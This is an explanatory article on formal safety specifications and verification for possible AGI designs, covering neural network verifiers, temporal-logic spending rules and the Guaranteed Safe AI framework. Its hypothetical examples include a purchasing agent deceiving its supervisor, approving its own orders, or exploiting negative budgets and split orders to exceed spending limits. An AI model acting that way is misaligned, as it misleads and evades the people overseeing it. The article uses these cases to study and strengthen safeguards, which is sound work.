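# Formal safety specifications for different kinds of AGI

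## What does it mean to prove an AI system safe, and what kinds of AGI might be built?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as required. Chip designers and makers of aircraft software have relied on it for decades, and since about 2017 researchers have been trying to extend it to neural networks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Nobody knows yet what architecture such a system would have, meaning the structure of its computation as distinct from the numerical values it learns in training. So it is hard to say what a proof of its safety would have to be about.

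### The basic query

A formal safety specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviours or effects of a system are acceptable. For neural networks it usually has two parts, as in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026): a condition on the input, and a condition that the output must meet whenever the input condition holds. Write f for the function that the system computes, X for the set of allowed inputs and ψ (the Greek letter psi) for the property required of the output. The question is whether

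∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x))

or in words, whether for every x in X the property ψ holds of f(x). A verifier is a procedure that proves this, or fails to. An input in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false is a counterexample. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that verifiers in practice work on the question from this other end: they search for a counterexample, and if they can show that none exists, they have proved the property.

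A small function, adapted from one of their examples, illustrates most of what can happen. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, computes their sum a = x₁ + x₂ and difference b = x₁ − x₂, and outputs a + b. The specification is that the output never exceeds 3.

Simple algebra proves this, because the x₂ terms cancel and leave an output of 2x₁, which is at most 2. But a real network has millions or billions of such steps, and automatic verifiers often use a cruder method called bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, ranges that are certain to contain the true values. Here a and b each lie between −2 and 2. If the method treats them as unrelated, it concludes that a + b lies between −4 and 4. The upper bound of 4 is above the limit of 3, so the verifier has no proof. It also can't find a counterexample, because the output never exceeds 2, so it returns "unknown".

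This verifier is sound, meaning it never certifies a system that violates the specification. It is not complete, because a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample. The usual way to achieve completeness is to split the inputs and try again on each piece. Here we can divide the square of inputs into quarters by the signs of x₁ and x₂. In the quarter where both are positive, a lies between 0 and 2 and b between −1 and 1, so the output is at most 3. The same crude arithmetic gives 3 or less in the other three quarters, which completes the proof. Four pieces were enough for this example, but for a large network the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

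If the specification had required an output of at most 1, the search would have ended with a counterexample such as x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where the output is 2.

Soundness is harder to achieve than completeness, and safety depends on it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that completeness alone is easy to achieve, since a program can look for violations by trial and error and report "safe" whenever it finds none. Such a program never rejects a safe network, but it also passes every unsafe network whose violations it misses. These errors are hard to detect even in serious tools, because on hard problems nobody independently knows the right answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) therefore includes a set of problems in which the designers planted counterexamples that standard search methods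 have trouble finding. If a tool declares one of those networks safe, it is unsound.

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the system on it once, but no single run can confirm that none exists. A certificate can. It is a mathematical object whose validity implies the property, and it takes far less computation to check than to find. For the tiny function, the certificate is the number 2. Multiplying the known bound x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, which is below the limit of 3.

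*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) applies the same idea to networks made of simple piecewise-linear units. The solver exports its multipliers as exact fractions and a small program does the arithmetic, so nobody needs to trust the solver. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that this check takes time linear in the size of the constraints and the fractions. The approach is useful only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier, as *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) states explicitly. Mature verifiers are big multi-platform libraries, and proving one correct directly would be nearly infeasible.

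### What a proof rests on

Testing means running a system on selected inputs and checking the outputs. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that this can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds an exception for when the set of inputs is finite, since one can then try them all. This exception technically applies to language models, whose prompts have a maximum length, but there are far too many possible prompts to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments in which such models handle text), there are 10⁵⁰ different prompts of just ten tokens.

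Statistical guarantees, which fall between testing and proof, bound the probability of a failure under an assumption about which inputs the system will receive. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, warns that this assumption may not hold in practice and that rare events can be missed. This is a problem if the rare event is a catastrophe, or if someone chooses inputs to cause one.

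Ordinary software shows what a proof adds and what it can miss. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment on a file-compression program with a machine-checked proof of correctness, written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. An AI agent ran the program more than 105 million times on inputs designed to break it and found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find two bugs that the proof didn't cover. One was in the part that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program depends on.

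The runtime was part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof's conclusion to hold for the real system, including the specification, the assumptions and the proof checker. For seL4, a small operating-system core with one of the best-known proofs in the field, *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code, 1,200 lines of start-up code, hardware that works as the formal model predicts, and the absence of devices that bypass the core and overwrite its memory. seL4's developers fairly present this list as an advantage, since a reviewer can concentrate on a few small items instead of many thousands of lines of code. But some assumptions about the physical world always remain, and only observation can support them.

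The specification may be the weakest part of a safety proof. Proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean", as seL4's developers put it. Participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop offered definitions of safety that ranged from "an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit" to "bad things do not happen". A verifier can check the speed limit once someone has defined speed and the car's surroundings mathematically, but "bad things do not happen" is too vague to check.

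Proof checkers can also fail, though rarely. In July 2026 Lean accepted a forged disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, then used the same method to "prove" that 0 = 1. A second, independently written checker also accepted the forgery. It did not share Lean's bug, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026), but the forger had also exploited a separate flaw in it. Lean's developers released a fix the day they received the report. The forgery required deliberate malice, so it casts little doubt on honest proofs, but it matters to anyone who plans to accept proofs from an untrusted source.

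The f in the query also differs from the program that runs, because verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, whereas computers round. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which in standard double-precision arithmetic comes to 0 when the computer works from left to right and 1 when it does the subtraction first. The usual rounding rule also makes the small function above return half the correct value at x₁ = 2⁻⁵³ and x₂ = 1.

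That error is harmless with a limit of 3, but other errors may not be. Szász and colleagues showed this by building networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic used to run them and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tried gave bounds that were wrong for the network in use, though correct for its mathematical model. For any architecture, a proof of safety is therefore a proof about a mathematical model of the system, and its value depends on how closely the real system follows that model.

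### The candidate designs

The transformer is the design behind today's large language models. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how a transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers, in which a mechanism called attention combines information from different positions in the text. Transformers that generate text produce one token, append it to the input and run again. The intermediate text a model writes for itself before answering is its chain of thought. An agent is such a model connected to tools, so that it can act, observe the result and continue. AGI built this way would be a much larger or better-trained agent, or a large number of agents working together.

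Other models do their intermediate work without writing it down, by passing their internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. The attraction is that a hidden state can carry much more information than a token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng et al., 2025) puts a token at about 15 bits and the hidden state of a typical small model at about 41,000. But people can't read these intermediate steps, so a safety rule about the content of the chain of thought would have nothing to apply to.

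State space models and other recurrent designs compress all earlier context into an internal state of fixed size, which they update with each new token, whereas a transformer's store of earlier context grows with every token.

Another family of systems, called neurosymbolic, combines learned parts with explicit logic or ordinary programs. For instance, a neural network might translate a request into a formal plan, and a conventional program might then check whether the plan breaks any rules. Established software verification methods can verify the program. The network is still just as hard to check, though it may not need to be trusted with as much.

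In a planner with an explicit world model, one component describes mathematically how actions affect the surroundings, and another searches for actions whose predicted results score well. Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. These approaches also need a mathematical description of the surroundings, but the verifier uses it, and the AI system itself may be of any kind.

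Finally, a system might keep learning after its release, or rewrite its own code. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that a transformer's weights, the numbers it learns in training, stay fixed while it is in use. The verification query implicitly assumes this, because f has to be one function. If the system changes after it is verified, the proof no longer applies unless it also covered every change the system could make.

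One system can combine several of these designs. For example, a recurrent model can write a chain of thought, and an agent can consult a world model or store what it learns.

### Will scaling be enough?

The clearest recent statement that it will comes from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Amodei has held since 2017 that new methods do not matter "very much" next to a handful of ingredients: computing power, the amount and breadth of data, training time, an objective that can keep scaling, and numerical stability. He put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%.

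Patel replied that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and custom practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet, so the companies may be scaling the wrong thing. He loosely attributed this objection to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Amodei agreed that models need far more data than people do and called this a puzzle, but guessed that it probably does not matter.

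Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took the opposite view in early 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted him as ruling out human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). Most other researchers seemed to agree. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 researchers for a March 2025 report, and TechSpot reported that 76% of them thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The Decoder reported that 60% expected human-like reasoning to require methods that are at least half symbolic. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in capability.

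The survey is the broadest evidence here, but it polled opinion in early 2025, and AI has advanced a lot since then. The term "current approaches" is also ambiguous. Amodei counts reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks as more of the same scaling, but someone else might call it a new method. His list of ingredients also doesn't include the transformer. If a company replaced it with a recurrent or looping design and kept adding computing power, Amodei could still be right about scaling, but every transformer-specific proof would be obsolete. So even someone confident about scaling has reason to ask how much of a safety case depends on the architecture.

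Proving different kinds of AGI safe raises the questions of which specifications, proof methods and certificates remain usable from one design to another, and what makes a design checkable at all. Two systems with the same behaviour can differ enormously in how hard it is to prove anything about them.

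## What can a safety specification say without mentioning the system's design?

Suppose a company gives an AI agent a purchasing account and forbids it to commit more than £10,000 in 24 hours without approval. This rule is about money, time and approval, so it makes sense whether the agent is a transformer or something else. The company would probably also like the agent never to mislead its supervisor. That requirement is much harder to carry over from one design to another, even though its wording doesn't mention design either.

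A safety specification can refer to the inputs and outputs of one network, the probability of a bad response, the order of actions over time, effects in the world, or the system's internal states. The system must provide something different in each case for the formula to have a meaning.

### Inputs and outputs of one network

The basic query, ∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x)), doesn't mention how f works. It requires only that the architecture have inputs and outputs with fixed meanings.

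Say that a small network decides the size of the next order. Its first input, s, is the amount in pounds that it has already committed without approval in the past 24 hours. Its second input is 1 if the next order has approval and 0 if it doesn't. The budget rule is then

∀s ∈ [0, 10,000]: s + f(s, 0) ≤ 10,000

Researchers usually write such queries in VNN-LIB, the standard specification language for neural network verifiers. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give the new version of the language a precise grammar and meaning. Apart from a line with the version number, the budget rule looks like this:

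```
(declare-network buyer
  (declare-input  X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))
(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 10000.0))
(assert (== X[0,1] 0.0))
(assert (> (+ X[0,0] Y[0,0]) 10000.0))
```

The last line is the opposite of the rule, because a VNN-LIB query describes the counterexample to search for.

The declaration at the top of a query gives only the shapes and number types of the inputs and outputs. Roy and colleagues deliberately left the network's internal architecture unconstrained, so that nobody has to rewrite a query after restructuring a model. They also list the minimum that a model format must provide for a query to have a meaning: number types, a representation of arrays and models, a way to refer to values inside a model, and a mathematical function for each model. In practice they expect people to use ONNX, the usual file format for trained networks,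 though nothing on the list is specific to it. ONNX still has no formal semantics. A working group has been writing one for a subset of the format since 2024 and has announced no release date.

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no official grammar, so different tools accepted incompatible variants. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output. To compare two networks, people had to merge them into one file, so the file they verified was not one they deployed. Version 2.0 allows several networks, several inputs and outputs for each, and several runs of the same network. With two runs, one can state, for instance, that the order never gets bigger when warehouse stock goes up.

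With two different networks one can state that a new design g stays close to an old design f:

∀x ∈ X: |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ

This could be useful when the architecture changes. If f never orders more than £9,900 and δ is £100, then g never orders more than £10,000, whatever its design. But someone still has to prove that f and g are close, and that proof has to account for the internals of both.

A specification's author who declares the number type as `real`, as above, explicitly permits the verifier to ignore rounding and accepts that its answer may be wrong for the network that actually runs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that every benchmark in the main track had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version and that the tools handled most of the new format.

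VNN-LIB cannot express time or probability. In the example, another program has to keep the running total s, and the proof is worthless if that program gets it wrong. Language models fit the format badly because they produce text, not an amount in pounds. If two language models divide text into different tokens, a query about one model's token numbers is also meaningless for the other.

### The probability of a bad response

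A language model usually picks its tokens at random from a distribution, so the same prompt can lead to many responses. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, therefore define the quantity to verify as a probability. For a prompt q,

P(q) = Σ μ(r | q) · Φ(r)

where the sum runs over all complete responses r, μ(r | q) is the probability that the model gives response r, and Φ(r) is 1 if r obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The specification is P(q) ≥ τ for some threshold τ, such as 0.999.

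The system has to supply μ. Wadhwa and colleagues get it by multiplying the probabilities of each token given the text before it. Transformers, state space models and models that reason in hidden states before each token all supply these probabilities, but a planner might not. If it always returns the same plan for the same request, P(q) is 0 or 1. If it searches at random, a distribution exists, but the only way to estimate it may be to run the planner many times. Sometimes the obstacle is commercial, since providers of closed models don't reveal the probabilities of all possible next tokens, as Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*.

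The function Φ, which researchers call an oracle, must be a procedure that always gives an answer. Wadhwa and colleagues accept anything from a text search to a trained classifier, and state that their guarantees hold only relative to the oracle. If the classifier misses an oddly phrased order from the model, the guarantee doesn't cover that order.

A high probability that each response obeys the rule also doesn't ensure that the system never breaks it. If each response obeys the rule with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the chance that a thousand responses all obey it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. And checking each response separately can't reveal that two acceptable orders add up to an unacceptable total.

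### Sequences of actions

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing what happens over time. Its formulas are true or false of a trace, which is a record of events in order. The formula □φ ("always φ") is true if φ holds now and at every later point in the trace, and ◇φ ("eventually φ") is true if φ holds now or at some later point. Both operators can have time limits. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) gives the example of ◇ with an interval [a, b], which requires φ to hold at some point between a and b time units from now.

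In temporal logic, "every request for approval eventually gets an answer" is written □(request → ◇answer). No finite log can show a violation of this specification, because the answer may still come. If the specification requires an answer within 48 hours, a log can show that the deadline was missed.

The budget rule also needs a sum over a period. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, extended temporal logic with sums for just this kind of purpose. Their main example is a rule against fraud, that no user may withdraw more than $10,000 from a credit card account within 31 days. The purchasing rule has the same form. Write ◆ for "now or at some time in the past", commit(i, a) for the event that the agent commits to order i for a pounds, and approve(i) for the event that an approver approves order i. Then let

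U = the sum of a over all pairs (i, a) for which ◆[0, 24h) ( commit(i, a) ∧ ¬◆approve(i) )

and the rule is

□ (U ≤ 10,000)

U is the total value of the orders the agent placed without approval in the past 24 hours, and it must never exceed £10,000. If the agent places unapproved orders worth £6,000 at 3 p.m. on Monday and £5,000 at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, U reaches £11,000 and the agent has broken the rule, even though it stayed below the limit on each calendar day.

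To apply this to a language-model agent, the company needs to turn the agent's behaviour into commit events. Kamath and colleagues describe such an agent as having three parts: a language model that maps text to text, a set of tools, and a runtime program that finds tool calls in the text and runs them. Their traces record the calls, the results, and the state of the tools. In the company's specification, each call to an ordering tool becomes a commit event.

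A state space model also maps text to text, so if the company swaps one in and keeps the same tools, the same runtime finds the same kind of calls and the formula doesn't change. A planner may produce actions such as "buy 40 pumps for £5,000" without any text. The company then needs a short new program to turn these actions into commit events, but the formula still doesn't change. The planner also has an advantage, because the whole plan exists before any money moves. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as deciding, before, during or after execution, whether a finite sequence of actions satisfies a temporal formula.

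An experiment by Kamath and colleagues gives this some support. They used their rules with several language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and the open model Qwen3-32B. As far as outsiders know, these are all transformers, so the experiment shows only that the rules carry over between transformer models. The argument that they carry over to other architectures rests on the definitions, which don't mention attention or layers. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) similarly defines a language model as any function from strings to probability distributions over tokens. Its logic adds probabilities to the temporal operators, so one can require □(U ≤ 10,000) to hold with probability at least 0.999.

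The system must therefore supply a reliable log of commitments, approvals and times. The approvals must come from outside the agent, or the agent could satisfy the rule by writing "approved" itself. In *Concordat* (2026), a framework for agents that follow fixed protocols, the model can request an approval, but only a separate function supplied by the application can grant or refuse it.

The log must also record every commitment of money, however it is made. An email that accepts a supplier's offer may be a binding contract, even though no ordering tool was involved. If the agent passes work to a second agent, the second agent's orders count too. The formula still applies when the design changes, but the company has to check the list of events behind it again, because the new design may be able to spend money in ways that the old one couldn't.

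### Effects in the world

An agent that buys £9,999 worth of useless goods every 24 hours obeys the budget rule and wastes about £3.6 million a year. The rule stands in for something the company cares about more, such as not running out of cash. A specification has to refer to consequences to state that goal directly.

Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, suggests an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. One way to write this is

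P_M(H | π) ≤ P_M(H | nothing) + ε

Here H is the harmful outcome, π is the agent's way of choosing actions, ε is the extra risk people will accept, and M is a world model, which gives the probability of H for each course of action. Suppose H is the company running out of cash this quarter, and its probability under M is 2% with no purchases and 2.4% with the agent. If ε is 0.5 percentage points, the agent passes, because it adds only 0.4 points of risk.

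The formula applies to an agent of any architecture, since π can be any system that acts. It depends heavily on M, though, and people disagree about whether anyone can build a good enough world model. M also has to include every action the agent can take. A model of what happens when an agent places orders doesn't cover a new agent that can also negotiate by phone.

Comparing the agent with doing nothing limits only the harm the agent adds, so an agent can meet the specification without doing its job. Suppose a company uses an agent to prevent shortages of a critical part. Let H be a shortage, and suppose its chance is 30% if nobody buys anything. An agent that leaves the chance at 30% meets the specification even with ε = 0, so a separate requirement has to define the agent's purpose.

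### Internal states

"The agent never intends to deceive its supervisor" is about the agent's internal state. One way to formalise it is to look inside the network. Let z be the values at some point in the network, d a detector that someone has trained to recognise deception in those values, and θ a threshold:

□ (d(z) ≤ θ)

A VNN-LIB 2.0 query can constrain z by declaring it as a hidden value and giving its name in the model file. This ties the formula to that model. Roy and colleagues note that even two networks with the same structure may use different names for corresponding parts. If the structures differ, there may be no corresponding part. For example, a state space model has no attention outputs, and a planner may keep its beliefs as a list of facts. For each new design, somebody has to choose a new z, train a new d, and find new evidence that d detects deception, so the same formula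 means something different for each design.

The alternative is to define deception through behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) does this with a causal model of a game, in which an agent S deceives another agent T about a proposition p if S intentionally causes T's decision, T has a false belief about p, and S does not believe p. Using B for belief, the requirement that S never deceives T is

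□ ∀p: ¬( S intentionally causes T's decision ∧ B_T(p) ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬B_S(p) )

Suppose the purchasing agent tells its supervisor that only an expensive supplier has pumps in stock, to get approval for a large order. The agent has deceived the supervisor if the claim is false, the supervisor believes it, and the agent doesn't.

The paper's definitions of belief and intention refer only to how agents behave, so in principle this specification also applies to a system with a different architecture. Unlike the budget rule, however, it can't be checked from a log, which shows what the agent ordered but not what the supervisor believed or what the agent was trying to bring about. The paper adopts a definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently, so applying the definition requires knowing what the system would do in circumstances that never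 arose. It also requires a causal model that includes the supervisor's beliefs. Nobody can get either from tool calls, so a new design needs a new investigation even if it has the same tools.

Some parts of honesty can be specified without mentioning the agent's design. The company can require that the spending total in each of the agent's reports equals the total in the accounts, and this rule works for any agent that writes reports. But an agent can mislead with true statements, for example by reporting its spending correctly and not mentioning the cheaper supplier. *Science of Safe AI* notes the general problem that formal verification often can't deal with semantic properties because they usually have no analytical form.

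### How specifications go wrong

A proof can be correct and still useless if the formula is wrong. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) gives a clean way to think about this. Let ⟦η⟧ be the set of behaviours that a person intends to allow, and ⟦ψ⟧ the set that the formula ψ allows. The formula is correct if the two sets are equal. If ⟦ψ⟧ contains behaviours outside ⟦η⟧, the formula is too weak, and a system can satisfy it and still do something unacceptable. If it leaves out behaviours that are in ⟦η⟧, it is too strict, which costs usefulness but not safety. (The paper calls a formula "sound" if it is not too weak and "complete" if it is not too strict. Other researchers use the two words the other way round, so it is worth checking which convention a paper follows.)

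The weakest specification is a vacuous one, which every system satisfies. For example, swapping the two bounds on s in the VNN-LIB query above would require s to be at least 10,000 and at most 0. No number meets both conditions, so there is no counterexample, and a verifier would report the rule as proved for every network.

Less extreme cases are easy to miss. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repetitions. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the specification didn't require the result to include every common element.

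Rules about spending go wrong in similar ways:

- *AIP* (2026), a protocol by which agents delegate authority to each other, puts a spending ceiling on each digital credential and leaves it to other software to keep track of the total. This is a reasonable division of labour, but anyone who mistook the ceiling for a budget would allow a dozen separate orders of £9,000.
- In the simplest version of the logic that Basin and colleagues use, two withdrawals of the same amount by the same person count once. With that version, an agent could place two £6,000 orders and the total would be £6,000. This is why commit(i, a) above includes an order number. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, solve the problem by adding the position in the log to each event.
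- An early version of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by handing a negative budget to another agent. The purchasing rule has the same hole unless it also requires a ≥ 0, since an order for −£5,000 would make room for another £5,000 of spending.

A formula that Kamath and colleagues call a faithful translation of a shop's refund policy may also have a gap. The policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card" and doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so it is too weak unless the refund tool checks this itself.

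Other formulas match the wording of the rule but not its intent. If the agent signs a 12-month lease at £9,000 a month, it is unclear whether it has committed £9,000 or £108,000. If it places an approved order for £8,000 at noon and an unapproved one for £5,000 an hour later, the formula in this section allows both, because only £5,000 lacks approval. But the English sentence could also mean that any order which takes the day's total spending above £10,000 needs approval. A finance director may have intended that reading, under which the second order breaks the rule.

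### From intent to formula

*Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) distinguishes what a person intends, the words they use, and the formula those words are translated into. Some errors are mistakes in translation. Others occur because the words fit more than one formula, so even a perfect translator has to guess. A program can't resolve that ambiguity by itself, because only the user knows which meaning they intended.

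One response is to ask the user about concrete cases. Lahiri describes a system called TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs from a request and looks for inputs on which they disagree. It then shows the user tests that each pair one of these inputs with a proposed output. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined", and never has to read a formula. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the method fits the purchasing rule well. The noon and 1 p.m. orders are the kind of case on which two readings disagree, and a finance director could answer a question about them in seconds.

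Another method is to test the specification before any system exists. Someone collects examples of acceptable behaviour, changes each one into something unacceptable, and counts how many of the changed versions the specification rejects. In Lahiri's account, this test exposed the empty-list problem. Over the whole evaluation, it found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones, all of which human labellers had missed. A log with two unapproved £6,000 orders would expose the double-counting error in the same way, if someone thought to include it.

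Language models can also write the formulas, with mixed results. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a standard planning language had the right meaning. Kamath and colleagues found that the best models could translate policies into their rule language. The tasks differ, since a description of a whole planning problem is much longer than a rule about refunds. The benchmark figures may also be out of date already, because models have improved so quickly.

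Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. This seems manageable for the budget rule, because a person can look at a log and judge whether the agent behaved acceptably. It works much less well for "never misleads its supervisor", because the supervisor is the natural person to judge the examples, and a misled supervisor will mark the example as acceptable.

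## Could the Guaranteed Safe AI framework cover every kind of system?

A limit on harm in the outside world can apply to an agent of any design, but checking it requires a model of how the agent's actions lead to harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) built a general framework around this requirement in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a dangerous system, and that its developers should have to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety.

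In their formal definition, a Guaranteed Safe AI system has four parts:

- The policy π gives a probability for each possible next action, based on everything the system has observed and done so far.
- The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system observes.
- The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a policy in a world model, such as the probability that no harm occurs.
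- The verifier V computes that number or estimates it, in which case it returns a range.

Write S for the set of world states, A for actions, O for observations, Π for policies and M for world models. Δ(X) means the probability distributions over X, 𝒫(X) the sets one can form from members of X, and (O × A)* any finite history of observations and actions. Then

π: (O × A)* × O → Δ(A)
m: S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S))
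ψ: Π × M → [0, 1]
V: Π × M → 𝒫([0, 1])

The system passes if V(π, m) lies within limits that people have decided to permit, ideally after public deliberation.

This definition represents the AI only by its policy π, so the AI's architecture doesn't matter. Because π depends on the whole history, it can even describe a system that keeps learning after its release, as long as everything the system learns from counts as an observation.

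Proving anything about the policy of a huge neural network is still extremely hard, so the framework also allows the verifier to check only the AI's outputs. The AI proposes a plan, which takes effect only if the verifier approves it. A plan can be far simpler than the network that produced it, and the guarantee holds even if nobody understands the network. It may also be easier to write a readable model of the world than to find a readable description of the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with chess, where the rules are much simpler than a strong player's policy. Developers could also reuse the world model and the specification when they switch to a new architecture, so each later guarantee would take less work.

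### Checking one purchase

Suppose the purchasing agent's company has £30,000 in the bank and must pay £25,000 in wages on Friday. A customer owes it £15,000. The accountants can't agree on the probability that the customer will pay by then, but they are confident it is between 92% and 99%. The specification allows at most a 5% chance of missing the wage bill.

The agent proposes to buy pumps for £8,000 today. That would leave £22,000, so the company could pay the wages only if the customer paid first. The chance of missing the wages would be between 1% and 8%. A verifier has to use the worst case, so it rejects the plan. If the world model had contained only the midpoint of the accountants' range, the chance would have been 4.5% and the plan would have passed. This is why m gives a set of distributions. Economists call uncertainty Knightian when nobody can justify one probability over another.

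The agent then proposes to spend £4,000 today and another £4,000 after the customer pays. This leaves at least £26,000 for wages whatever the customer does, so the verifier approves. The certificate is one line of arithmetic, 30,000 − 4,000 ≥ 25,000, and anyone can check it without knowing what kind of system made the proposal.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model, though. If a tax bill missing from the model arrives on Thursday, the company may still fail to pay the wages. The definition therefore requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where possible.

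Dalrymple and colleagues add two safeguards for when the world model is wrong. A monitor can check whether events stay within what the world model allowed, and hand control to a simpler, trusted backup system if they don't. Approval can also expire after a fixed time, because small chances of error accumulate over many steps, as they do over many responses from a language model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

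### Degrees of rigour

The framework covers a family of approaches, some much more demanding than others. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lower levels | Middle levels | Upper levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none. 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: machine-learned causal models, tested against models made by people. 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws. 5: none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
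| Specification (0–7) | 0: none. 1: the intuitions of human judges. 2: ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties. 4: logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some concepts. 5: rules built from parts that AI writes and people audit | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety properties. 7: everything people might want in every context |
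| Verifier (0–10) | 0: none. 1–3: improvised, standardised or randomised tests. 4–5: automated searches for failures | 6–7: searches that would cover every input if they ran forever. 8: searches that also show how much remains unchecked after a limited time | 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure. 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" counts only verifier levels 8 to 10 as strong enough for a high-assurance guarantee. The wages example has a level 3 model, a level 3 specification and a level 10 verifier. Developers can mix levels within one system, for example by modelling the system's sensors precisely and human behaviour much more loosely.

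### The case for proof everywhere

Tegmark and Omohundro, who co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, had already made a broader proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They want society to build proof checks into its infrastructure. They start from proof-carrying code, a 1998 idea of the computer scientist George Necula, in which a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification. They extend it to machines through "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks whether an action complies with a formal specification before allowing it.

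They apply this to a group of terrorists who use an AGI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make its DNA and spread it with drones. Under their proposal, the biochemical design system would produce only designs proven safe for humans. The DNA synthesis machine and the drones would not run without a proof of safety, and chips in data centres would not run uncertified AI programs.

All this relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A checker for the proof language Metamath needs only about 300 lines of Python, and no AI, however intelligent, can find a valid proof of a false statement.

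Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems the only path to controllable AGI. They base their argument on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AGI may find.

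This argument is a good reason to prefer systems with proofs, but it proves less than the title suggests. A safe design for a closed system with finitely many states always has a proof, since one could in principle list every state the system can reach. But that proof may be far too long to write down, so failing to find one doesn't show that the system is unsafe. If the property concerns people or viruses, the theorem applies only to the axioms that describe them, so the argument works only if somebody has already written an adequate world model.

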